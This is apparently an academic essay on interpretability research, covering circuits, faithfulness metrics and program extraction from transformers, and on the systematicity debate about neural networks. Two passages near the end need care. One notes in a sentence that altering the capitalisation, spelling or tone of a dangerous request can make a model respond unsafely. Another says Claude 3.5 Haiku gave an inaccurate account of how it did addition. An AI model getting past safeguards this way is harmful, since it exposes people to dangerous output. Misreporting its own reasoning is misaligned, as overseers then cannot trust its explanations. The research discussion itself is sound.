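The best-known circuit in a language model dates from 2022, when Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". A three-step algorithm finds it: list the names so far, remove any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. They traced these steps to three main groups of attention heads:

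- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) work at the end of the prompt. They read this record and turn the next group's attention away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its score.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, and some of them do things that aren't part of the algorithm. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to limit the penalty in training when the model is wrong. Backup name movers take over the copying only when a researcher disables the regular ones. The description also leaves out the MLPs. Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP after the first with little harm, but removing all of those together left the model unable to do the task.

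To measure faithfulness, they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output and compared the result with the full model. The score is

faithfulness = (circuit's score for Mary − circuit's score for John) / (full model's score for Mary − full model's score for John)

The full model's gap averaged 3.56, and the circuit kept about 87% of it. The missing 13% doesn't measure how much of the process the circuit leaves out, because omissions can cancel. If the circuit lacks one head that favours "Mary" and another that favours "John", the gap may barely change. The gap is also averaged over prompts, so overshooting on some can offset falling short on others. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the circuit contained everything the model uses and nothing else. Their circuit did better on these tests than a naive circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest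 one.

Wang and colleagues generated all their sentences from 15 templates, and GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the same model got 79.7% of the prompts right. The two studies may have scored answers differently. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, but the model gave the right name an average probability of 49%, so some other word could sometimes have been more likely than both. The three-step algorithm gives the right name every time, so we can't use it to predict which fifth of the prompts the model will get wrong.

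Lindsey and colleagues mark what their diagrams of Claude 3.5 Haiku leave out. The artificial features they trained don't exactly reproduce the output of the model's MLPs, so they add the difference to the diagram as an error term. An error term can affect later features, but it has no label, and the diagram doesn't show what produced it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that such diagrams also don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. That fraction depends on the method as much as on the model, because a diagram may fail when its features are poor, even if a good description exists.

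An incomplete description is therefore weak evidence for 8c. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs for future work, and someone may still describe them in everyday terms.

### Informal: from labels to testable hypotheses

"Name mover" is a verbal label, and it isn't obvious what evidence would show it to be wrong. Wang and colleagues made it more precise by calculating what these heads would output if they attended only to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But a label that is accurate in one setting can be misleading in another. The circuit also includes induction heads, which other researchers knew for continuing repeated patterns. Here they help to detect that "John" is a repeat, a role one would not have predicted from their usual label.

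Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, requires a researcher to specify which components matter and which facts about the input each one responds to, precisely enough that the whole hypothesis can be tested. The test replaces each component's activations with those from a randomly chosen input that agrees on these facts but may differ in every other way. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that a duplicate token head records only that a name is a repeat and where it first appeared. The head's output for "When Lisa and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" should then work just as well in the prompt about Mary and John. If the model's performance drops, the hypothesis left out something that matters.

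Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should change nothing if the hypothesis is right, whereas an interchange intervention swaps in a value that should change the answer in a predicted way. Causal scrubbing can therefore reveal influences that the researcher never thought of. However, the hypothesis that every component responds to every detail of the input always passes, so a good score is informative only if the hypothesis is also simple.

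The method is also expensive. A strict version has to treat every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that this is often impractical. Most researchers use a cheaper test like Wang and colleagues': remove part of the network, an operation called ablation, and see how well the rest performs. Miller and colleagues list six choices that such a test involves:

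| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the network | Heads and MLPs, single neurons, features |
| What to remove | A component, one connection between components, a whole path |
| What to put in its place | Zeros, random noise, an average, the value from another input |
| Where in the text | Every token, or only certain tokens |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a run on an altered input |
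| Which part to change | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They reviewed seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices. When they varied the choices for published circuits, including the indirect-object circuit, seemingly minor changes often altered the scores significantly.

Two tests can both measure how well a circuit reproduces the full model, yet one can be stricter than the other. In the first, we run the model on an altered prompt with three unrelated names, then restore the circuit's components to their values on the normal prompt. Information from the normal prompt can then travel from these components along connections outside the circuit. In the second, we run the model on the normal prompt but give every connection outside the circuit its value from the altered prompt. This test is stricter because information from the normal prompt can reach the output only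 through the circuit.

The replacement values matter too. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences that followed the same templates but had three unrelated names. These averages preserve what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only had to choose the right name. If they had used zeros, it might also have had to work out that a name was needed. The 87% faithfulness score therefore depends on what the experimenters count as background. The same is true of any figure for how much a description leaves out, so defenders of either view can choose a measure that favours them.

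### Imprecise: replacing a network with code

A computer program that can replace a network is a formal and complete description of it. The only remaining question is how precisely the program matches the network.

Researchers can make a good match more likely by restricting how the network learns. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes one such method, which Friedman and colleagues published in 2023. They limit training to weights that correspond to a valid program in RASP, the language that Tracr compiles into transformers. Variables can take only a fixed set of values, and each attention head must select particular tokens instead of spreading its attention. We can read the result as code, but it tells us little about what an ordinary transformer would have learned.

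Other researchers start with an ordinary network and try to extract the program. Michaud and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks on 62 algorithmic tasks. Their automatic method turned each network's activations into whole numbers, worked out how each step changed these numbers, and wrote the result as Python code. It produced correct programs for 32 of the tasks.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, first translate a whole transformer into a version of RASP. The translation is exact if a rescaling step in each layer behaves like a fixed linear operation, as it nearly does in many of their networks. They then delete or simplify lines as long as the program still gives the same answers as the network.

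One task was to find the most frequent letter in a string. The exact translation of a one-layer network had 56 lines, and the translation of a four-layer network had 16,201,616. Both shrank to the same three lines, which calculate each letter's share of the string and use the shares as scores. For "aabac" the shares are 3/5 for a, 1/5 for b and 1/5 for c, so the answer is a.

This matters for the word "tractable" in hypothesis 8c. The long program is complete and precise, and each line works mostly with tokens and positions, which are everyday concepts, but nobody could use it to understand the network. The three-line program can be used that way, but it may not match the network exactly. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program's predictions agree with the network's at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

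They trained networks with one to four layers on strings of up to about 50 tokens, then tested them on strings of up to 150. Extraction worked only for networks that could handle the longer strings:

| Type of task | Handled longer strings | Programs extracted | Failed on longer strings | Programs extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting or copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

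These successes support the implementational view more than most evidence from language models does. The networks learned from examples, and a short program predicts their answers, even at lengths absent from training. But Huang and colleagues kept the network that generalised best for each task, so their sample favours networks that behave like programs. For some networks that failed on longer strings, the researchers couldn't find a short program that predicted the answers even at the training lengths.

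The extracted programs also keep some of the network's numerical character. In the sorting program, each number's attention is strongest on the numbers slightly larger than it and weaker on those further away. A later step turns the resulting blend into a single choice. The variables stand for everyday things, but the program combines them by weighted averages, much as Smolensky expected.

Huang and colleagues have not tried their method on language models. They think a short program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, but that the model might contain short programs for particular tasks.

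### Networks with most of their connections removed

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI got closely fitting descriptions another way, by training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many units.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations. For each task they removed as many units as they could while keeping the model's loss below a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. One circuit decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One of its units detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or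 double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, all of which they could describe.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further, reporting that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, but that this does not work in ordinary models.

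The close fit comes from using sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret. They examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and fully explained only some of what they found. They also acknowledge that larger models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

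### Noise or structure?

If a symbolic program predicts a network's answer 90% of the time, an implementational theorist can say that the network runs the program and that something interferes in the other 10% of cases. A calculator with a failing battery may show a wrong answer, but we wouldn't conclude that it was only approximately adding. On this view, the program describes the network's competence, and the errors are failures of performance.

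Smolensky used the same two terms but explained the relation between them differently. In his electrical network, the same process obeys Ohm's law under ideal conditions and breaks it under difficult ones. If trained networks work like this, we should be able to predict the structure of their errors from the units and weights but not from the program.

An experiment could separate the two positions. One team would write the best symbolic program for a task, with an account of errors in the program's terms, such as the number of steps or items to remember. Another team would write an account based on the network's units. Both teams would predict the network's errors on new inputs before running it. The most useful inputs would be pairs that the program treats alike but the units do not. If the network fails on one member of each pair, as the second team predicted, the errors aren't noise.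 If neither account predicts the errors, the question stays open, because a better account of the units might still exist.

Gao and colleagues came close to this experiment with a circuit that decides whether to end a Python list with "]" or "]]". The obvious description is that the model counts how deeply the list is nested. But the circuit calculates an average. An attention head finds the share of tokens so far that are opening brackets, and another head checks whether the share is high enough. Here is how this would work if the cut-off were 0.15:

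| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Share | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit, and both occurred. On long lists, the model's mistakes closely tracked the strength of the signal that carries the average. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, but the researchers didn't show that those models use the same circuit.

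The average explains why the model treats nested lists as flat. A defender of the nesting program might say instead that long lists strain the model's memory, but that would only explain why it makes mistakes, not why it makes this one. The defender could also change the program to "divide the number of opening brackets by the number of tokens and compare the result with a cut-off". This program is short and precise and uses only familiar concepts, but people don't judge nesting by the share of brackets in a text, so it no longer describes the skill in the concepts people use for it. The theorist would also have found it only by looking at the circuit. The example therefore supports Smolensky's prediction that errors have structure, but gives little support to his claim that no precise conceptual-level account will be usable.

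Wen and colleagues' study of carrying in addition gives weaker evidence of the same kind, because their account predicts how often the model will fail but not which sums it will get wrong.

The indirect-object task would suit a full test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses it partly because GPT-2 Small gets some prompts right and others wrong, and it looks for signs of failure in the model's internal features. A full test would also need a rival prediction from someone who believes the model runs the three-step algorithm. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues compared their predictions with those of a symbolic account with its own theory of errors.

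## If a network behaves as a symbol system would, must it be one?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument starts from the fact that anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Nobody has a "punctate" mind, one that understands the first sentence but not the second.

A Classical system easily explains why the ability to represent "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" comes with the ability to represent "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". It represents the first sentence as I(a, b, c), where I stands for "introduced" and the letters stand for the three people. Building that expression takes the relation, the names and a rule for combining them, and the same parts are enough to build I(b, c, a). The system can also infer "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" by replacing a with "someone", and the same replacement works for the other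 two names. A network might represent the first sentence without representing Ann, Bill or Claire separately, so being wired to represent that sentence doesn't guarantee that it can represent the other.

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents the argument as a dilemma for connectionists. Either their networks are not systematic and fail as models of human thought, or they are systematic only because they implement a Classical architecture, in which case psychologists can learn nothing new about thought from them.

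The philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1993 that the argument relies on basic features of networks, which a network that implements a Classical architecture also has. If the argument were sound, such a network would lack systematicity too, but everyone agrees that it would be systematic. Hadley objected that Classical systems can also lack systematicity. A programmer could write a grammar that allows only the name a in first position, and that system would represent I(a, b, c) but not I(b, c, a).

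Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas answer both points in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They argue that the restricted grammar needs an extra clause that someone would have to justify, so Classical systems are still systematic by default. They also argue that the debate was always about what explains systematic behaviour, not whether networks can produce it. Fodor and Pylyshyn advised connectionists to present their networks as implementations of Classical systems, which makes sense only if networks can behave as those systems do. This reading avoids Chalmers's objection, but the argument then no longer predicts that networks will fail any particular test.

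### A language with four sentences

Goodale and Mascarenhas use a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, to illustrate the difference between behaving systematically and explaining that behaviour. If R means "saw", aRb might be "Ann saw Bill". One mind could store the four sentences as a list of unanalysed items. Another could store two names, the relation, and a rule that puts a name on each side of the relation. Both minds understand the same sentences, so no test within the language can tell them apart.

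Now suppose that every speaker turns out to have all four sentences. A list can hold any of the 16 possible selections from the four, and nothing about lists makes a complete list more likely than one containing only aRa and aRb. Under the rule, a speaker who knows the relation and one name has one sentence, and a speaker who also knows the other name has all four, so nobody can have aRb without bRa. The rule therefore explains a pattern that would be a coincidence if speakers had lists.

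Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that a list may be the most efficient way to store such a small language. They claim only that we need some level of description in which a, b and R appear separately, because otherwise we can't state the pattern. This is a weaker conclusion than Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. If the speakers have lists in their heads, the symbolic description captures what the lists have in common, but something else, such as the way speakers learned the language, must have made every list complete.

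Behaviour can provide evidence about what a speaker has stored. Russin and colleagues describe an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates make 100 sentences. A speaker might know the 20 words and how to combine them, or might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately. Evans suggested teaching the speaker a new name in a single sentence and checking whether they understand it with the other nine predicates. A speaker who had learned each sentence separately could not understand these new sentences. Machine-learning researchers test neural networks in similar ways.

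### A network that practises learning languages

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn by training an ordinary transformer with a new method they called meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning means learning to learn. They gave the network a few examples from each of many small artificial languages and trained it to work out the rest of each language.

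The languages pair made-up words with rows of coloured discs. Each language has four content words, which name colours, and three function words, which repeat or rearrange discs. The examples might be:

- dax → red
- fep → blue
- kiki → green
- dax blicket → red red red
- fep blicket → blue blue blue

If the query is "kiki blicket", the answer is three green discs. The examples and the query form one long input. Words change their meanings from one language to the next, so the network has to work out from the examples that "blicket" means "three times". It trained on 100,000 of these problems. Its weights then stayed fixed, so it had to learn each new language while processing the input, as language models learn a task from a prompt.

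The main test used three function words. "Thrice" repeats a colour three times, "after" swaps the parts on either side of it, and "surround" puts one colour on both sides of another. One colour word appeared in the examples only on its own, and the query combined it with function words. Lake and Baroni gave the same problems to people, who needed no special training. They reported that one version of the network, which they called algebraic, was perfectly systematic. They also trained a version on people's answers, which often reflect shortcuts that depart from the rules. Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, say that networks trained in this way capture the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models.

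### What the re-tests found

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the algebraic version on 100 new queries that used the same three function words. They ran each query with every possible pairing of words and colours. The network was always right on 51 queries, sometimes right on 24, and never right on 25.

If blue is the colour that appeared only on its own, the network could answer "blue surround blue after blue thrice" but often failed on "red surround blue after blue thrice". In the second query, "red surround blue" gives red, blue, red, and "blue thrice" gives three blues. "After" puts the second part first, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network gave this answer for 46% of the pairings, or 70% if we also accept the answer that results from grouping the words differently. Lake suggested shuffling the order of the examples, which raised these figures to 64% and 86%.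 But the order would not affect a system that had worked out the rules, so the improvement is also evidence against systematicity.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then varied other things that should make no difference to someone who has understood the rules:

| What they varied | Result |
|---|---|
| The colour that appeared only on its own | 16% correct with yellow, 62% with green |
| The same, with shuffled examples | 41% correct with yellow, 76% with red |
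| A rule that repeats a disc 2 to 8 times, as in training | Learned, but accuracy fell as the number rose |
| A rule that repeats a disc once or 9 times | Not learned |
| Copying an answer of such a length from the examples | Failed |
| New training that left out 4 repetitions | "Repeat 4 times" not reliably learned |

The failure with nine repetitions is the least surprising, because the network never had to produce more than eight discs in training. The last result is more surprising, because a person who understands "repeat three times" and "repeat five times" would presumably understand "repeat four times".

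Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, re-tested what seems to be another version of the model, running every query ten times. It got only 41%, 52% and 54% right on its three worst languages, and in the worst one it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "three times". These are its weakest results, so they reveal little about its typical performance. More importantly, in 179 of the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni held back for testing, the combination of rules had already appeared in training under different words and colours. The model could therefore have scored well by remembering combinations of rules and matching words to them.

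These results come from one small transformer that knew a few made-up words and six colours, so they do not show what current language models can do. Lake and Baroni's paper reported that GPT-4 got 58% on their task, but OpenAI has since released much stronger models. Nobody tested people on the new queries, either. Infinite Faculty's *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a 2026 blog essay defending connectionism, notes that adults who have just learned something new may give the systematic answer only 70% to 90% of the time.

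Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that a person's competence can be systematic even if their performance is not. For example, someone who once had a bad experience with a man named Bill might stumble over a sentence about Bill. This defence doesn't help the network, because the algebraic version was supposed to be the model of competence. They also complain that Lake and Baroni never explain how the training guarantees systematic behaviour, an objection that would apply even to a network that made no mistakes.

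### From "could be" to "must be"

Suppose a future network passes every test of this kind. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, it must then be implementing a Classical architecture. Russin and colleagues point out that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that it may be, since networks can implement Classical architectures. We would need another premise to conclude that it must be.

The four-sentence language shows that behaving like a symbol system isn't enough to make something one. A mind with a complete list of the language's sentences behaves perfectly systematically, even though none of its representations has parts.

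If we define "Classical" as "behaves systematically", any network that behaves systematically is Classical, but calling it Classical can't explain why it behaves that way. Russin and colleagues describe this as treating the behaviour as constitutive of a Classical architecture instead of diagnostic of one. Spots are diagnostic of measles because they are evidence of an infection that we can identify in other ways. If "measles" just meant "having spots", we couldn't explain a patient's spots by saying that the patient has measles. Symbolic psychology became popular partly because behaviourism seemed only to redescribe what people do, and this definition would bring back the same problem.

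A better argument is that there may be very few ways to be systematic. No one could store a list of every English sentence, so a system that handles new sentences well must have some general method, and perhaps the Classical method is the only one that works. Russin and colleagues answer that the options may seem so few only because our imagination is limited, and that even a small set of solutions can contain several. Studies of networks' inner workings support them. For example, Grant and colleagues' recurrent networks and small transformers both counted almost perfectly but used different methods. Smolensky's tensor products show that a system can combine fillers and roles without storing a token of each part.

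For the same reason, the success of networks doesn't show that minds don't need symbols. Eliminativists might say it does, since nobody builds symbols into a transformer, but training can produce structures that designers didn't build in. The symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B are a partial example. Russin and colleagues therefore think that researchers have to look inside the networks, and that successful ones will probably reproduce some aspects of Classical theory and depart from others.

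Connectionists still need to explain why there are no punctate minds, and they could point to the training data. In Li and Webb's experiments, varied training data enabled transformers to handle a word in a new role. Children hear the same names in many positions, so they may all learn to be systematic without the brain's architecture requiring it. Russin and colleagues note that if people acquire this ability through practice, older children should be better than younger ones at combining rules, and they cite some evidence that they are.

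A Classical theorist would find this explanation too weak, because it makes punctate minds unlikely but not impossible. To find out which is right, we would need to know what happens to a child who hears "Ann" only as a subject and "Bill" only as an object, but no child grows up that way.

### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths and colleagues propose to resolve the dispute by placing symbols at Marr's computational level, as a description of the problem, and networks at the algorithmic level. They compare this to psychologists' use of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. People's guesses may agree with the formula because it gives the right answer to the problem they face, even if nothing in their heads applies it.

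The first part of their argument is that the traditional evidence for symbolic algorithms no longer favours them. Psychologists inferred that the mind runs on symbols from people's ability to combine ideas freely, produce new sentences and learn from few examples. Networks now do these things too. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Image models can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. If networks can do these things without running symbolic programs, people's ability to do them doesn't show that the mind runs such programs.

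The second part explains why symbols are still needed. Networks have these abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems, such as natural language, computer code and mathematics, so to explain a network's behaviour we have to mention the system it learned to approximate. In the four-sentence language, for example, the training data from speakers would include all four sentences, and the network might store them as a list. The list would be complete because the speakers followed the grammar, so the grammar explains the network's behaviour even though no part of the network represents it.

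The proposal assumes that these networks don't run symbolic programs, but Griffiths and colleagues don't claim to have established this. They say symbolic theories could regain support at the algorithmic level if researchers found that networks produce these behaviours by implementing symbolic systems. They also concede that changing the capitalisation, spelling or tone of a dangerous request can lead a language model to respond unsafely, which looks more like piecemeal knowledge than a general rule.

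Their point about training data can also support the Classical side. If networks are systematic because their data are, we still need to explain why the data, which people produced, are systematic. A Classical theorist can say that people produce systematic language because they think in symbols, and that networks merely copy the results. Griffiths and colleagues note that symbolic systems are also a large part of people's experience, both within a lifetime and over generations. That may explain how each child becomes systematic, but not how the first speakers did. The objection shows that we can't learn where systematicity originally came from by studying a network trained on human language, though it doesn't prove that the first speakers ran symbolic programs.

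Another difficulty is that children don't learn as language models do. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions of tokens. Models trained on a human amount of text produce much less impressive language. Many models also train on large amounts of computer code, which children don't. Russin and colleagues add that people don't seem to need formal schooling to be sensitive to the structure of sentences or to geometric shapes. If networks need extensive practice with symbolic systems and children don't, then children must have something that the networks lack, which could be a Classical architecture or a different kind of network.

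Natural language itself may not be a symbolic system in the required sense. Russin and colleagues describe how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed formal languages for science but doubted that they were good models of ordinary speech. The logician Richard Montague later argued that there is no important theoretical difference between formal and natural languages. If Carnap was closer to the truth, a grammar idealises the training data as well as the network. A network that departs from the grammar might then model the language better than the grammar does, so we couldn't assume that each departure is an error.

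### What does "merely" add?

To say that networks merely implement symbolic programs is to claim that a symbolic program exactly describes what a network does, and that psychologists can therefore ignore the network. Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed both, and wrote that the internal states of such a network would be "irrelevant for psychological theory".

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accepted that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this makes it irrelevant. Their clearest example concerns speed. Neurons are slow, so a mental process that takes less than a second can't involve more than about 100 steps in a row. One way to add two numbers is to take 1 from the second and add 1 to the first, repeating until the second is 0. This always gives the right answer, but it needs a million steps to add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000,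 which most people can do in under a second. So we know from facts about the hardware that people don't add this way.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had replied that the limit excludes nothing, because nobody knows whether the firing of neurons is the right thing to count. Chater and Oaksford answered that the limit would exclude many algorithms even if it were 10 or 100 times higher. A limit of 10,000 steps, for example, would rule out adding these numbers by ones, but not the method people learn at school, which needs only a few steps. Facts about implementation can therefore help psychologists choose between algorithms, but the example doesn't show that the right algorithm isn't symbolic.

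Their other examples go further, because the implementation contributes to the reasoning itself. Suppose Fred walks past your window every morning at nine to buy a newspaper. When you see him, you infer that he is about to buy one. You wouldn't infer this on Christmas Day, or if he were being mugged or already reading *The Times*. A Classical program has to store these exceptions or find a general category that covers them, such as "distracting situations". A road accident, though, might distract Fred from buying his newspaper but not from getting to work, so every rule would need its own version of the category.

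Chater and Oaksford thought that networks might avoid this problem, and borrowed an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. A network represents chimpanzees and gorillas by similar patterns. When it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the changes to its weights also make it more likely to infer that gorillas do, unless it has learned otherwise. The similarity of the patterns produces this default inference, so no one has to write a rule for it. In a program that stores arbitrary codes for the two animals, learning about one has no effect on what the program infers about the other. Chater and Oaksford offered this as a toy example, and admitted that research on such networks was at an early stage. If the example is right, however, the way a system implements its symbols partly determines what it infers.

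Philosophers often argue that implementation doesn't matter because different physical systems can have the same mental states. Sam McGrath and Jacob Russin reject this inference in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, using chess as an example. People can play with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so being a pawn doesn't depend on size or shape. Someone who knows the rules can study pawn strategy without looking at the pieces. But someone who has to work out the rules by watching games would learn a lot from seeing that the eight pieces in the front row are all alike. Psychologists are in the second position because they don't know the mind's rules in advance.

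McGrath and Russin also find an ambiguity in the word "implementation". In the strict sense, a system implements something by exactly following a complete specification, such as the rules of chess. Cognitive scientists often use the word more loosely, when the specification is incomplete. A researcher might say that a network implements "compositionality", for example, though no one has specified exactly what that involves. McGrath and Russin argue that "not all implementation is 'mere'" and accuse Fodor and Pylyshyn of switching between the two senses. A successful network easily counts as an implementation in the loose sense, but there would be nothing left to learn from it only if it were an implementation in the strict sense.

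This distinction limits when we can say a network "merely" implements a symbolic program. If Smolensky and colleagues compile a program into a transformer, the transformer merely implements it, because the program came first and is complete. But when a network learns from examples, researchers have to find the program by studying the network. For example, Gao and colleagues had to trace a circuit to find the averaging rule a model uses to close brackets.

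A Classical theorist can reply that this shows only how we discover the program. Once the observer has learned the rules of chess, the shapes of the pieces no longer matter. Similarly, if researchers extract a program that matches a network exactly, they can then ignore the weights. This reply is sound, but only if the match is exact. If the program fails in ways that only the weights explain, psychologists will still need the weights.

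### Steps written outside the network

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, or write a program and run it. The text they produce is symbolic, because written expressions contain their parts.

Connectionists anticipated this in 1986, when Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton discussed formal reasoning in a chapter on sequential thought. As Infinite Faculty summarises their view, people are good at recognising patterns but not especially good at logic, so they write symbols down to break a hard problem into steps they can see how to do. The chapter called this "real symbol processing", and with practice people learn to do some of it in their heads.

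The essay argues that language models do mathematics in much the same way. In 2024 a DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A language model guided its search for proofs, which it wrote in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. In 2025 a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached the gold-medal standard. In 2026 a general-purpose language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. The essay concludes that symbol systems are useful tools for an intelligent system but are not the source of its intelligence.

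The comparison between 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence for this, because the underlying models also improved that year. The author also acknowledges that the companies haven't fully explained how their models found the recent results, and that the models probably wrote equations or programs along the way. It's clearer that mathematicians don't work only by formal rules. Many published attempts to prove the Jacobian conjecture contained errors, which would be surprising if people reasoned by applying exact rules to symbols.

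A neural network can make a system's behaviour systematic by writing and running a program, without any change to the network itself. Suppose a model has to turn aRb into bRa for any two names. It could write one line of code that swaps the first and last items, then run it on a million pairs. The interpreter, the ordinary software that executes the code, is a Classical machine, and it guarantees the correct result for every pair, including pairs of names the model has never seen. The network only had to write the line of code, so testing the whole system on new names would not show whether the network can swap names by itself.

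When a language model writes its steps in words, the network reads the text so far and produces each new token, and no interpreter carries out the steps. The closest comparison is Smolensky's account of conscious rule following, in which a network retrieves a verbal rule and follows it. His network stores the rule internally, whereas a language model's written steps are outside the network, like a person's notes. In both cases, hypothesis 8c applies only to what happens within each step.

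So both sides can accept that written reasoning follows rules. An implementational theorist may see it as a Classical program made visible, and Smolensky can treat it as the conscious processing he had already set apart. To decide between them, researchers have to study how the network gets from one written step to the next.

Written reasoning changes what we can conclude from some of the failures described above. Woydt and colleagues criticise Lake and Baroni's network for having to answer in one go, with no chance to check its guesses against the examples. A language model that writes out its reasoning could guess that a word means "three times", find that this contradicts one of the examples, and try "twice". It might then solve the whole task systematically even if each step depended on fallible pattern recognition.

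The text may also misrepresent what the model did, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition did. But Claude gave that explanation after the answer, so it couldn't have affected the sum. Steps written before the answer can affect it, and researchers can test whether they do by changing one of them. If a model adding 36 and 59 has written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", they could change the carried 1 to a 0 and let the model continue. An answer of 85 instead of 95 would show that the model used the written carry, but not how it worked out that 6 + 9 is 15.
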